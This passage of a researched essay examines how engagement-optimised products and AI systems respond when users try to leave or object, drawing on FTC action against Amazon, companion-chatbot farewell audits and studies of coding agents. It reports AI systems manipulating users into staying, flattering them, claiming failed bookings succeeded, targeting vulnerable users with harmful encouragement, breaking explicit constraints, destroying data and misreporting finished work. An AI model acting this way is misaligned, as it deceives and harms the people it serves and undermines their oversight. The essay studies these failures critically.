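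The FTC identifies several dark patterns here: extra pages that obstructed cancellation, animation and colour that drew attention to the options for staying, and warning icons near the option to cancel that made users anxious about losing something.

The FTC is a little harsh when it stresses in its complaint that only one of the five final options cancelled the membership immediately. "End on [date]" also ended it, when the current billing period ran out, and some people may have preferred that even though it came without a refund. The FTC also acknowledges that Amazon designed the pages to tell people which benefits they would lose and how else they could pay. That could explain one page, but not why Amazon asked people to reconsider on three in a row.

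According to Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*, leaked internal documents showed that Prime cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced its cancellation process. We can't tell from that figure how many people found a reason to stay and how many gave up trying to cancel. The FTC also alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent. If it did, keeping the membership was a goal Amazon imposed on them from the start.

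Amazon told Vice in 2023 that the FTC's claims were false. It had made cancelling Prime simpler shortly before the lawsuit, but the FTC said it still took five clicks on a computer and six on a phone, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Used Dark Patterns to Dupe Prime Subscribers*.

The FTC and Amazon settled in September 2025, and a federal judge entered the order on the 25th, according to Mealey's *FTC Reaches $2.5 Billion Settlement In Suit Against Amazon Over Prime Charges* (2025). The FTC announced that Amazon would pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers affected by unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation. Amazon also had to add a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel the same way they had signed up, without difficulty or delay.

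The settlement resolved the allegations without a verdict. In PBS News' *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*, a spokesman says Amazon and its executives "have always followed the law" and work hard to make joining and cancelling simple. But the FTC said company documents showed employees discussing the problem. One comment called leading customers to unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". So some people at Amazon seem to have read the complaints and cancellations as evidence of a mistake.

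### When users say goodbye to a chatbot

In a chat, the conversation itself can make it hard to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They first checked how often users say goodbye by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg".

| Source of the conversations | Number | Share with a farewell |
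|---|---|---|
| Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008 | 2,650 | 23.2% |
| Flourish, an AI companion for wellbeing | 20,810 | 11.5% |
| An earlier study of loneliness, with a companion based on GPT-4 | 2,198 | 11.8% |

Most conversations had no farewell, but the rate rose with length and passed 50% among some of the longest. Longer conversations give the search more chances to find a match, which may explain part of the rise. Still, a goodbye is an unusually clear signal that someone intends to leave, and unlike closing the app, it gives the software a chance to respond before they go. Someone who types "gtg" may wait for an answer, and the app can use that moment to let them go or try to keep them.

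The researchers tested how six popular companion apps respond to goodbyes by sending each one 200 farewells. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a preset message such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers labelled the replies and agreed on nearly all of them.

The latest version of the paper reports manipulative replies to 37.4% of farewells, or 374 of 1,000 replies from five apps. The first version reported 43%. In the latest version, the rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Chai and Replika have millions of active users, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

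The sixth app, Flourish, served as a contrast case and gave no manipulative replies. It is a public benefit corporation focused on mental health, and the only one of the six that did not sell premium extras. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but a single app can't show whether its business model, its purpose or something else was the reason.

The audit also doesn't show that the companies planned these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Character.ai's users write their own characters, so a possessive boyfriend character may be clingy because a user wrote him that way. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether training rewards, developers' instructions or something else produces the behaviour.

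### What the replies do to people

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them. In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion based on GPT-4, and then had to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of the tactics. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye and a fictional app's reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

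| Tactic | What the reply did | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Said a neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Premature exit | Suggested the user was leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | Claimed to exist only for the user and begged them to stay | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
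| Pressure to respond | Complained about not getting an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | Announced "one more thing" without saying what it was | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | Described grabbing the user's arm and refused to let them go | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carried on as if the user had not sent one | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

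The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline result, that engagement after goodbye rose by up to 14 times, comes from the messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. The baseline was close to zero, so people sent about three more messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer. That is little time for one person on one evening, but an app can use the same tactic at every goodbye.

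Participants rated their anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment just after the reply, and the researchers tested which of these could explain the extra engagement. Curiosity explained some of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger was linked to more messages and words for every tactic, but not to more time, which fits people sending a quick objection. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

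A further experiment with 1,160 people supports the finding about enjoyment. The "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship with the chatbot. In a 2026 summary of the research, the HBS AI Institute adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people engaged when they sense an intent to manipulate them.

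The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, even when the reply described grabbing their arm, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening. Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". An app that counts messages would record each repeated refusal as engagement, so a developer looking only at that count would conclude that the manipulative reply had worked.

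These participants had not chosen to leave, since the researchers told them when to say goodbye. Someone with a bus to catch might be harder to delay, and a lonely person who has talked to the same companion for a year might be easier. De Freitas and colleagues call for longer studies in real apps and for research on teenagers.

### Whether users will punish the tactics

Some manipulative replies backfire on the company. Emotional neglect, pressure to respond and restraint all raised people's intention to quit the app and to warn others about it. After the main experiment, a participant posted Jessie's reply on Reddit, where others called it "clingy" and "possessive".

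But the most effective tactic, the "one more thing" reply, didn't provoke this backlash. People who saw it were no more likely to want to quit than those who saw a neutral goodbye, although they rated it as more manipulative. Participants rated only one imagined exchange, so the results may not predict what people would do after months of such replies. They still suggest that developers can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a design is harmless.

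People also often fail to report manipulation when they have the chance. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns such as flattery and favouring particular brands. Participants could flag manipulative replies, but 80% never flagged one that contained a dark pattern. Without help, they followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Showing a warning when a dark pattern appeared cut this to 53.7%, though it didn't lead people to flag more replies or report greater awareness.

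The study had about 30 people in each group, so the size of that effect is uncertain, and it did not test replies to a refusal. It does suggest that users can need protection from influence they never object to. Such influence is harder to detect in the logs, because a well-made hook shows up only as a longer conversation, without the angry "let me go" that other designs provoke.

### Sexual advances after a user objects

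Companion chatbots can also keep producing content after a user says no to it. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) examined about 35,000 negative Google Play Store reviews of Replika and found about 800 that described unwanted sexual behaviour. Some users wrote that the chatbot had continued after they told it to stop.

The sample includes only people who wrote a negative review, so it can't show how common this is. The researchers also relied on users' reports and did not see the conversations. But the reviews are good evidence that the problem occurred, and they describe a more serious failure than a delayed goodbye. A user who objects to a sexual message has clearly and specifically refused it. The chatbot can honour that refusal by changing the subject, so the user should not have to leave a companion they otherwise like to make the advances stop.

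### Engagement hooks in general assistants

General assistants can use milder versions of the same tactics. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on nine kinds of undesirable social behaviour, including flattery, claims to have feelings and engagement hooks. It defines an engagement hook as any tactic that prolongs the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependence beyond what the user asked for. A model might withhold information to create a cliffhanger, make the user feel guilty for being away, or tell them to come back anytime. A reply doesn't count as a hook if the user asked for a chatty companion.

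The test uses 969 opening messages. Some come from real ChatGPT conversations, and others are versions that language models rewrote to make bad behaviour more likely. The researchers checked each message only for the kinds of behaviour it had already produced in at least one model, which gave 3,147 checks. They also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of up to five turns. The table shows how often some of the models failed a check, across all nine kinds of behaviour.

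| Model | Failed checks on opening messages | Failed checks in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 55.6% | 67.0% |
| Grok-3 | 67.3% | Not tested |

The researchers chose messages that tend to cause trouble, so these are not the failure rates a typical user would see. The rates for longer conversations are also higher partly because a single bad reply counts as a failure. The comparison between models is more useful. Grok went from the worst result to the best in 19 months, which suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour quickly. Grok-4.7 also had the lowest rate for engagement hooks. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. Claude-Opus-4.6 used hooks in 36.3% of the relevant checks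 without extended thinking and 34.1% with the largest thinking budget.

Hooks are hard for an automatic judge to score. The main judge, Claude-Opus-4.6, found them in 49.3% of the replies it checked for them, while GPT-5.4 found them in 79.3% of the same replies. On a small sample, two people agreed with each other about hooks 95% of the time. Claude-Opus-4.6 agreed with them 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 57.5%, so 49.3% is probably closer to what people would find. Small changes in a user's wording also changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other behaviour.

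The choice of judge hardly affects the overall ranking of models, but it does affect how often a given model is found to use hooks. The definition of a hook is also broad. Many people would consider "Feel free to reach out anytime" ordinary politeness, and users can easily ignore it. It would help to score such phrases separately from guilt and cliffhangers, which pressure the user to stay.

Huang and colleagues did not design the test around farewells, so a good score doesn't show that a model will accept a goodbye. A developer could check this directly by repeating the audit of companion apps on a general assistant and adding a second goodbye to see whether the assistant accepts it.

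### A single honest offer

A reply to a refusal can be helpful rather than manipulative. Someone who cancels because of the price may be glad to hear about a cheaper plan, and someone going abroad for three months may prefer to pause. On its second cancellation page, Amazon told people on government assistance that they could get a discount, which some may not have known. Removing every such offer would save each person a few seconds, but some would lose a service they wanted to keep on better terms.

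The best case for a retention offer is therefore that it gives the person new information that could change their decision. This case only holds if the information is true and complete, and it doesn't justify repeating the offer on the next page, when the information is no longer new. The company can put the offer next to a working cancel button, so that people who aren't interested don't need an extra click.

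The same test works in conversation. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" makes people stay to find out what it is. "Your notes from today aren't saved yet" looks similar, but the user can act on it or leave without writing another message. If a user tells a fitness assistant to cancel their running plan, the assistant could confirm the cancellation and mention once that a walking plan is available. If the user says no or doesn't answer, it should not bring up the walking plan again the next evening.

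A company that offers a cheaper plan to people who try to cancel can check whether the offer informs them or wears them down by tracking those who accept it. If the plan suits them, most should still be using it some months later. If many cancel at the next bill or never open the service again, the offer probably only delayed their refusal. This is a better measure than the number of cancellations prevented at the time of the offer, which rises in both cases.

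## Training for engagement and approval

A developer can write a manipulative goodbye on purpose, but training can also produce one that nobody planned. Training makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn a high reward. If the reward is based on continued use, replies that keep people talking score higher than replies that let them leave.

Suppose a fitness assistant is trained with a score of 1 for each message that gets a reply and 0 for each that doesn't. Three people stop writing to it after its fifth message. One has the running plan she wanted, one has a bus to catch, and one is annoyed at being told to run in the rain. The fifth message scores 0 in all three cases. The assistant could have scored 1 with the first person by leaving something out of her plan.

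Unlike a robot that treats a push as noise and learns nothing from it, an assistant rewarded for engagement does learn from people leaving, but only that it should have been more engaging.

### A chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) tested rewards of this kind on Chai, one of the companion apps in the farewell audit. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is very weak by current standards, so the effect sizes are out of date. But few companies have published experiments like these on their own users.

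The researchers labelled the chatbot's past replies automatically, based on what users did next. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back, so the last reply in every conversation counted as a failure. In another, a reply failed if the user pressed a button to get a different one. The researchers then trained a second, smaller model to predict these labels. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and showed only the one with the highest predicted score.

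The first scheme, using 12 million labelled replies, made conversations 51% longer than without scoring. A separate test followed new users for 30 days.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

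The paper's abstract reports both conversations up to 70% longer and a retention gain of over 30%, but the table shows that the version with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%.

Rewarding replies that kept users talking lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. Learning from requests for a different reply, a mild form of pushback, roughly doubled the retention gain and barely changed conversation length. The margins of error are about ±4.5 percentage points, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Low star ratings were also more useful than high ones. Training the scoring model to avoid replies with one or two stars made conversations about 10% longer, while training it to seek the maximum of four stars made no clear difference. Users gave four stars 84% of the time, so a top rating carried little information.

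Even a company that cares only about keeping its customers therefore has a reason to study their objections. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether using the app benefited anyone.

### How use can rise while welfare falls

A guest at a party eats a whole bowl of crisps, and the host refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a similar example to introduce a model of people whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences. The model assumes a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only what they do.

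The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of each item, such as a video or a chatbot's message.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the person still has something to gain from the next one.
- p is the chance that an item pulls the person on to the next one regardless.

A session has two phases. In the first, the person gains v − W from each item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, they have had all they wanted, but the pull keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs them W. Adding the phases together gives

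session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The person can foresee this and stays away altogether if their welfare would be negative. In an invented example, v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

| Pull (p) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0, because the person quits | 0 (staying would give −4) |

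If a platform gradually increased the pull, use would climb from 5 items to 9 and then collapse. The platform could also reach 9 items by making its content interesting for longer. With no pull and a q of 8/9, a session lasts 9 items and welfare is 9. The platform can't tell these two cases apart by session length, although the person is nine times better off in the second.

Usage can be a misleading measure of welfare even when nothing is addictive. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If p stays at 0 while v falls to 1.3 and q rises to 0.9, sessions double from 5 items to 10, but welfare drops from 5 to 3. A chatbot that spreads one answer over ten messages also increases usage while reducing welfare.

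### Staying and coming back

In this model, impulse can affect how long a session lasts but not whether the user starts one. Someone who regrets talking to a chatbot until two in the morning can take that into account when deciding whether to open it the next evening. Returning is therefore better evidence of what they want than sending one more message. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking both return visits and session length, since longer sessions among fewer users are a warning sign.

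People who have longer conversations with a chatbot do not always return more often. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that, in data from Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, the people with the longest conversations came back for fewer conversations. This is only a correlation, and some of those people may have satisfied their curiosity in one long visit.

Returning is imperfect evidence too. A notification or a link from a friend can start a visit the person didn't plan, and the model leaves out habits that build up over time. A return visit also shows only that the person expects more from the chatbot than from the alternatives. For someone with nobody to talk to, the alternatives are poor, so a chatbot doesn't have to be very good to beat them.

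Despite these problems, engagement often tracks value. People stay longer with a tutor who explains things well. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare when no content has much pull and all of it is about equally valuable. Some pull can even be worth having. In the example, welfare would rise from 5 to 6.5 if raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raised v from 2 to 2.5. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) cites a finding that longer conversations went with higher ratings across chatbots in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. It adds that users of the bot it describes may have become dissatisfied once the novelty wore off.

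Usage data is also plentiful, while few people answer surveys. A developer would be foolish to ignore usage data, but needs other evidence to tell whether a rise in use is good news.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Rewarding a model for approval, such as a thumbs up, penalises it for saying things people don't want to hear. This differs from rewarding continued use, because a user can approve of a reply and then leave, so the model isn't penalised every time someone leaves.

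On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down to the several rewards already used in training. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, for example by telling a user who jokingly proposed a soggy cereal café that the idea had potential. It also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

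OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the favorable test results and user reactions. Two days after the release, it changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

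Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI narrowed many candidate updates to a handful. Employees said that users were more likely to come back daily to the one it released. OpenAI's choice among whole models was similar to the way Chai's software had picked the most engaging of four replies.

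Return visits were therefore a misleading signal here, although they are the better signal in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. That model assumes people can judge how much a visit will benefit them, and someone whose chatbot keeps calling their ideas brilliant may be unable to judge that.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It then said it would test for sycophancy before releases and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. But the immediate fix was incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it partly because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

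OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Two months later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT warned employees that a newer and safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a year-end goal of increasing daily users by 5%. A business target can have a similar effect to a training reward if managers use it to choose between models.

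Some users resisted the correction itself. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people, and many protested that its replacement was cold. They may have been losing something that helped them or something they had come to depend on, and we can't tell which from the protests alone. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company that October over a range of alleged violations.

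### Learning whom to manipulate

The GPT-4o update flattered nearly everyone, so people noticed within days. A model that flattered only those who rewarded it would be much harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could produce such a model. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users.

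In one setting, users asked the model to book something, but the booking tool returned an error that users could not see. Because users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Training reduced complaints without fixing the booking failures.

In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Most gave high ratings to sensible advice, but a minority gave high ratings to encouragement. A short background description of each user made the minority sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

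Spot checks could miss this. If 2% of users were vulnerable, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of finding no vulnerable users (0.98⁵⁰). Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed it, with the model trained on 2% vulnerable users scoring about the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

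The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a developer should be wary of accepting it as grounds for overriding a user.

The users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some of them would reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful when trained this way.

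### What long conversations can show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chats of 19 people whose chatbot use had ended in psychological harm, by their own or their families' account. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of human labellers on about 78% of a sample.

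The researchers estimated how much longer a conversation continued after each kind of message, adjusting for how far along it already was. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot described itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer.

These messages may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have been more likely to invite them. Romantic role-play also takes a long time in any case. Moore and colleagues accept that the messages could either promote heavy use or result from it. Everyone in their sample reported harm, so they could not compare these conversations with long, harmless ones. To find out, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's replies at random, as De Freitas and colleagues did with goodbyes.

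If claims of sentience come before longer conversations in the training data, for whatever reason, a scoring model like Chai's will tend to score such claims highly, and users will see more of them.

The amount of use is ambiguous in the same way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

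In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. Most participants had started with practical tasks, such as work or school assignments, and had drifted into personal matters without noticing. One realised this only when they wondered why a conversation had been so upsetting.

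Many participants knew the risks and carried on. One couldn't afford therapy at $200 or even at a reduced rate, and others didn't want to burden their friends. One participant wished there were a person to talk to instead. A developer who saw only their return visits would count them as satisfied customers, even though some were using the best option they could afford.

Vecchione and colleagues blame designs that optimise for engagement. Their interviews are good evidence of how people come to rely on chatbots, but they can't show what companies reward in training. The researchers also recruited only current users, so they missed anyone who had tried a chatbot for support and given up.

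### Measuring what use costs the user

The most direct check on engagement is to ask people afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement data can be trusted, since surveys get too few answers to replace it. If satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. A platform can also ask how long people had meant to stay. It shouldn't aim only to reduce the time they stay beyond that, because an app that nobody opens would also meet that goal.

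It matters when users are asked to rate a conversation. A user flattered about their plan for a café may be delighted at the end of the conversation but feel differently a month later, after the café has failed. Asking again once the advice has had time to work or fail takes longer, but it makes it harder for a sycophantic model to score well.

Users' responses to break reminders can also provide evidence of how strongly a chatbot pulls them to keep chatting. People who are still getting something out of a session will carry on, while those who stayed only because of the pull can leave. If many leave, the pull was probably strong. OpenAI added such reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. Its published example had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither let users report that they had stayed too long or that the chat had been useless.

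Many recommendation systems have a "not interested" button, which lets people object to one item without leaving. Someone who keeps watching celebrity gossip but also keeps pressing the button is sending conflicting signals. Pressing the button is more deliberate, so it is probably the better guide to what they want. But a system trained mainly on viewing time may keep recommending gossip.

An outsider can test whether such a button works by creating two accounts with the same viewing history and pressing it on only one of them. Suppose gossip starts at 20% of recommendations on both accounts. If it later falls to 18% on the account that used the button and 19% on the other, the button does almost nothing. The tester would need many pairs of accounts to rule out chance, and should check again weeks later in case the topic comes back.

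For an assistant that interrupts people, developers can include the interruption in the reward:

reward = extra runs − c × number of reminders

Here c is the penalty for sending one reminder, measured in runs. Suppose c is 0.05. On a weekday evening, a reminder raises the chance of a run from 0.30 to 0.33, for a net value of 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02, so the assistant should not send it. On a Saturday morning, a reminder raises the chance from 0.30 to 0.45, for a net value of 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, so the assistant should send it. Without the penalty, the assistant would send both, since each makes a run more likely.

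The developer should penalize every reminder, not only those the user dismisses. If only dismissals lowered the assistant's score, the assistant could raise it by making reminders harder to dismiss. The right value of c also differs between people, so the user should be able to change it. Someone training for a race, for example, may welcome three reminders a day.

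## Pushback against AI agents and training on it

Unlike a reminder, which only prompts a person to act, an AI agent does things itself, such as editing files or sending email, so a person who disagrees has to correct or stop it. The best records of these corrections and interruptions come from programmers who use coding agents, language models that read and change a project's files and run commands.

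### How often programmers push back

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public software projects. In the September 2026 version, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. A language model sorted the pushback into three kinds:

- A correction supplies missing information or redirects the agent. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field it could have used.
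- A rejection undoes or refuses the agent's work. One user reverted changes that the agent had already saved to the project and asked for a completely different approach.
- A failure report tells the agent that something is broken. One agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still not working.

In all three examples, the user still wanted help with the task, so the agent had to change its means and not its goal.

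One user asked for a change to a project's README file, and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted it and sent the same request again, word for word. Users often interrupt when the agent has finished planning and is about to change the code. The step that ends planning made up 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption but only 0.1% of all actions. An agent that shows its plan first can therefore get some objections before much work is wasted.

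Users pushed back in nearly half of all turns, but a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. The most common type of user had a stable goal and kept making precise corrections until the result was right. Eliminating pushback would mean eliminating this normal way of working. Some pushback is still avoidable, since Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

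The sample includes only people who installed a logging tool from the company Entire and published their logs, so it is not typical of all programmers. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. The tool saves a log with the finished code, so it may miss sessions in which someone gave up and threw everything away. Even in the recorded sessions, people deleted about 30% of the code the agents wrote, and they could do this without mentioning it in the chat.

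### What programmers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what users objected to in 20,574 sessions. More than a quarter of those sessions came from an earlier version of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint may refer to an instruction from several messages earlier. It recorded an episode only if the programmer had objected, and it had to quote the messages that showed the objection. The first pass produced 29,896 records. A second pass checked whether the quotations supported each record and discarded nearly half, leaving 16,118. In many of the discarded records, GPT-5.4 had flagged agent behaviour that the programmer never complained about. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them genuine.

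| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 26.95% | Added endless scrolling when asked for pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Declared a feature complete just before it failed with an error |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
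| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in current files |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | Changed the shape of the slides when asked why one was landscape |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.87% | Joined two commands in a way the computer did not accept |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several categories.

The most common cause, in 36.49% of episodes, was the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Unclear instructions accounted for 15.36%, acting before checking the project for 11.11%, and expanding the task for 9.47%. In 26.85%, the log didn't show the cause. These figures are less certain than the number of episodes, because two human labellers agreed on the cause only 65% of the time.

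Better guesses about what users want would therefore not fix the largest group of problems. An instruction such as "Change only this column" leaves little to infer. The agent had the right goal but pursued it in a way the programmer had ruled out.

An agent can also mistake a question for an objection. When a programmer asked why a slide was landscape, he or she wanted an explanation, but the agent changed the document. The programmer then had to say that the whole presentation should be landscape.

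Tang and colleagues found only about 5 episodes per 100 turns in command-line sessions, far below the 45.7% Baumann and colleagues reported in SWE-chat, but the two studies count different things. Baumann and colleagues labelled every message separately and included mild redirection, while Tang and colleagues combined messages about the same breakdown into one episode and kept only well-supported episodes. Anyone who quotes a pushback rate should say which of these it measures.

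### Who fixes the problem

A resolution is visible in the logs for only 9.33% of the episodes. Some of the other problems may also have been solved, because people are more likely to report a problem than to confirm a fix. Among the 1,504 visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the user's correction in 91.49%, the programmer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

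The share that needed a correction is high partly because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the programmer had objected. They left out any mistake that the agent caught before anyone noticed, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents correct themselves in general. It does show that when a programmer has to object and the outcome is visible, the fix usually comes from the objection.

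Most of the episodes did no harm beyond wasted effort and lost trust. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, perhaps because programmers watched closely and objected in time. Episodes became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved broken constraints or false progress reports. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than it rewards following instructions or reporting honestly, which are harder to measure.

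Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the programmer had told them to stop, or kept marking tasks as done without the approval the programmer had required. In one SWE-chat session, the agent repeatedly changed the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections.

In a more serious case, a programmer wanted to let people log in without a password. The agent changed the service that stored the user accounts, and the programmer wrote that this had destroyed existing users' data. The agent's next changes would have deleted the accounts again. When the programmer pointed this out, the agent agreed and wrote that it needed to stop touching those settings. An agent can repeat an action after a user objects to it, and its agreement is weak evidence that it will behave differently next time.

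### The OpenClaw inbox incident

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used it to sort her email. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in its files.

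Yue then asked the agent to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

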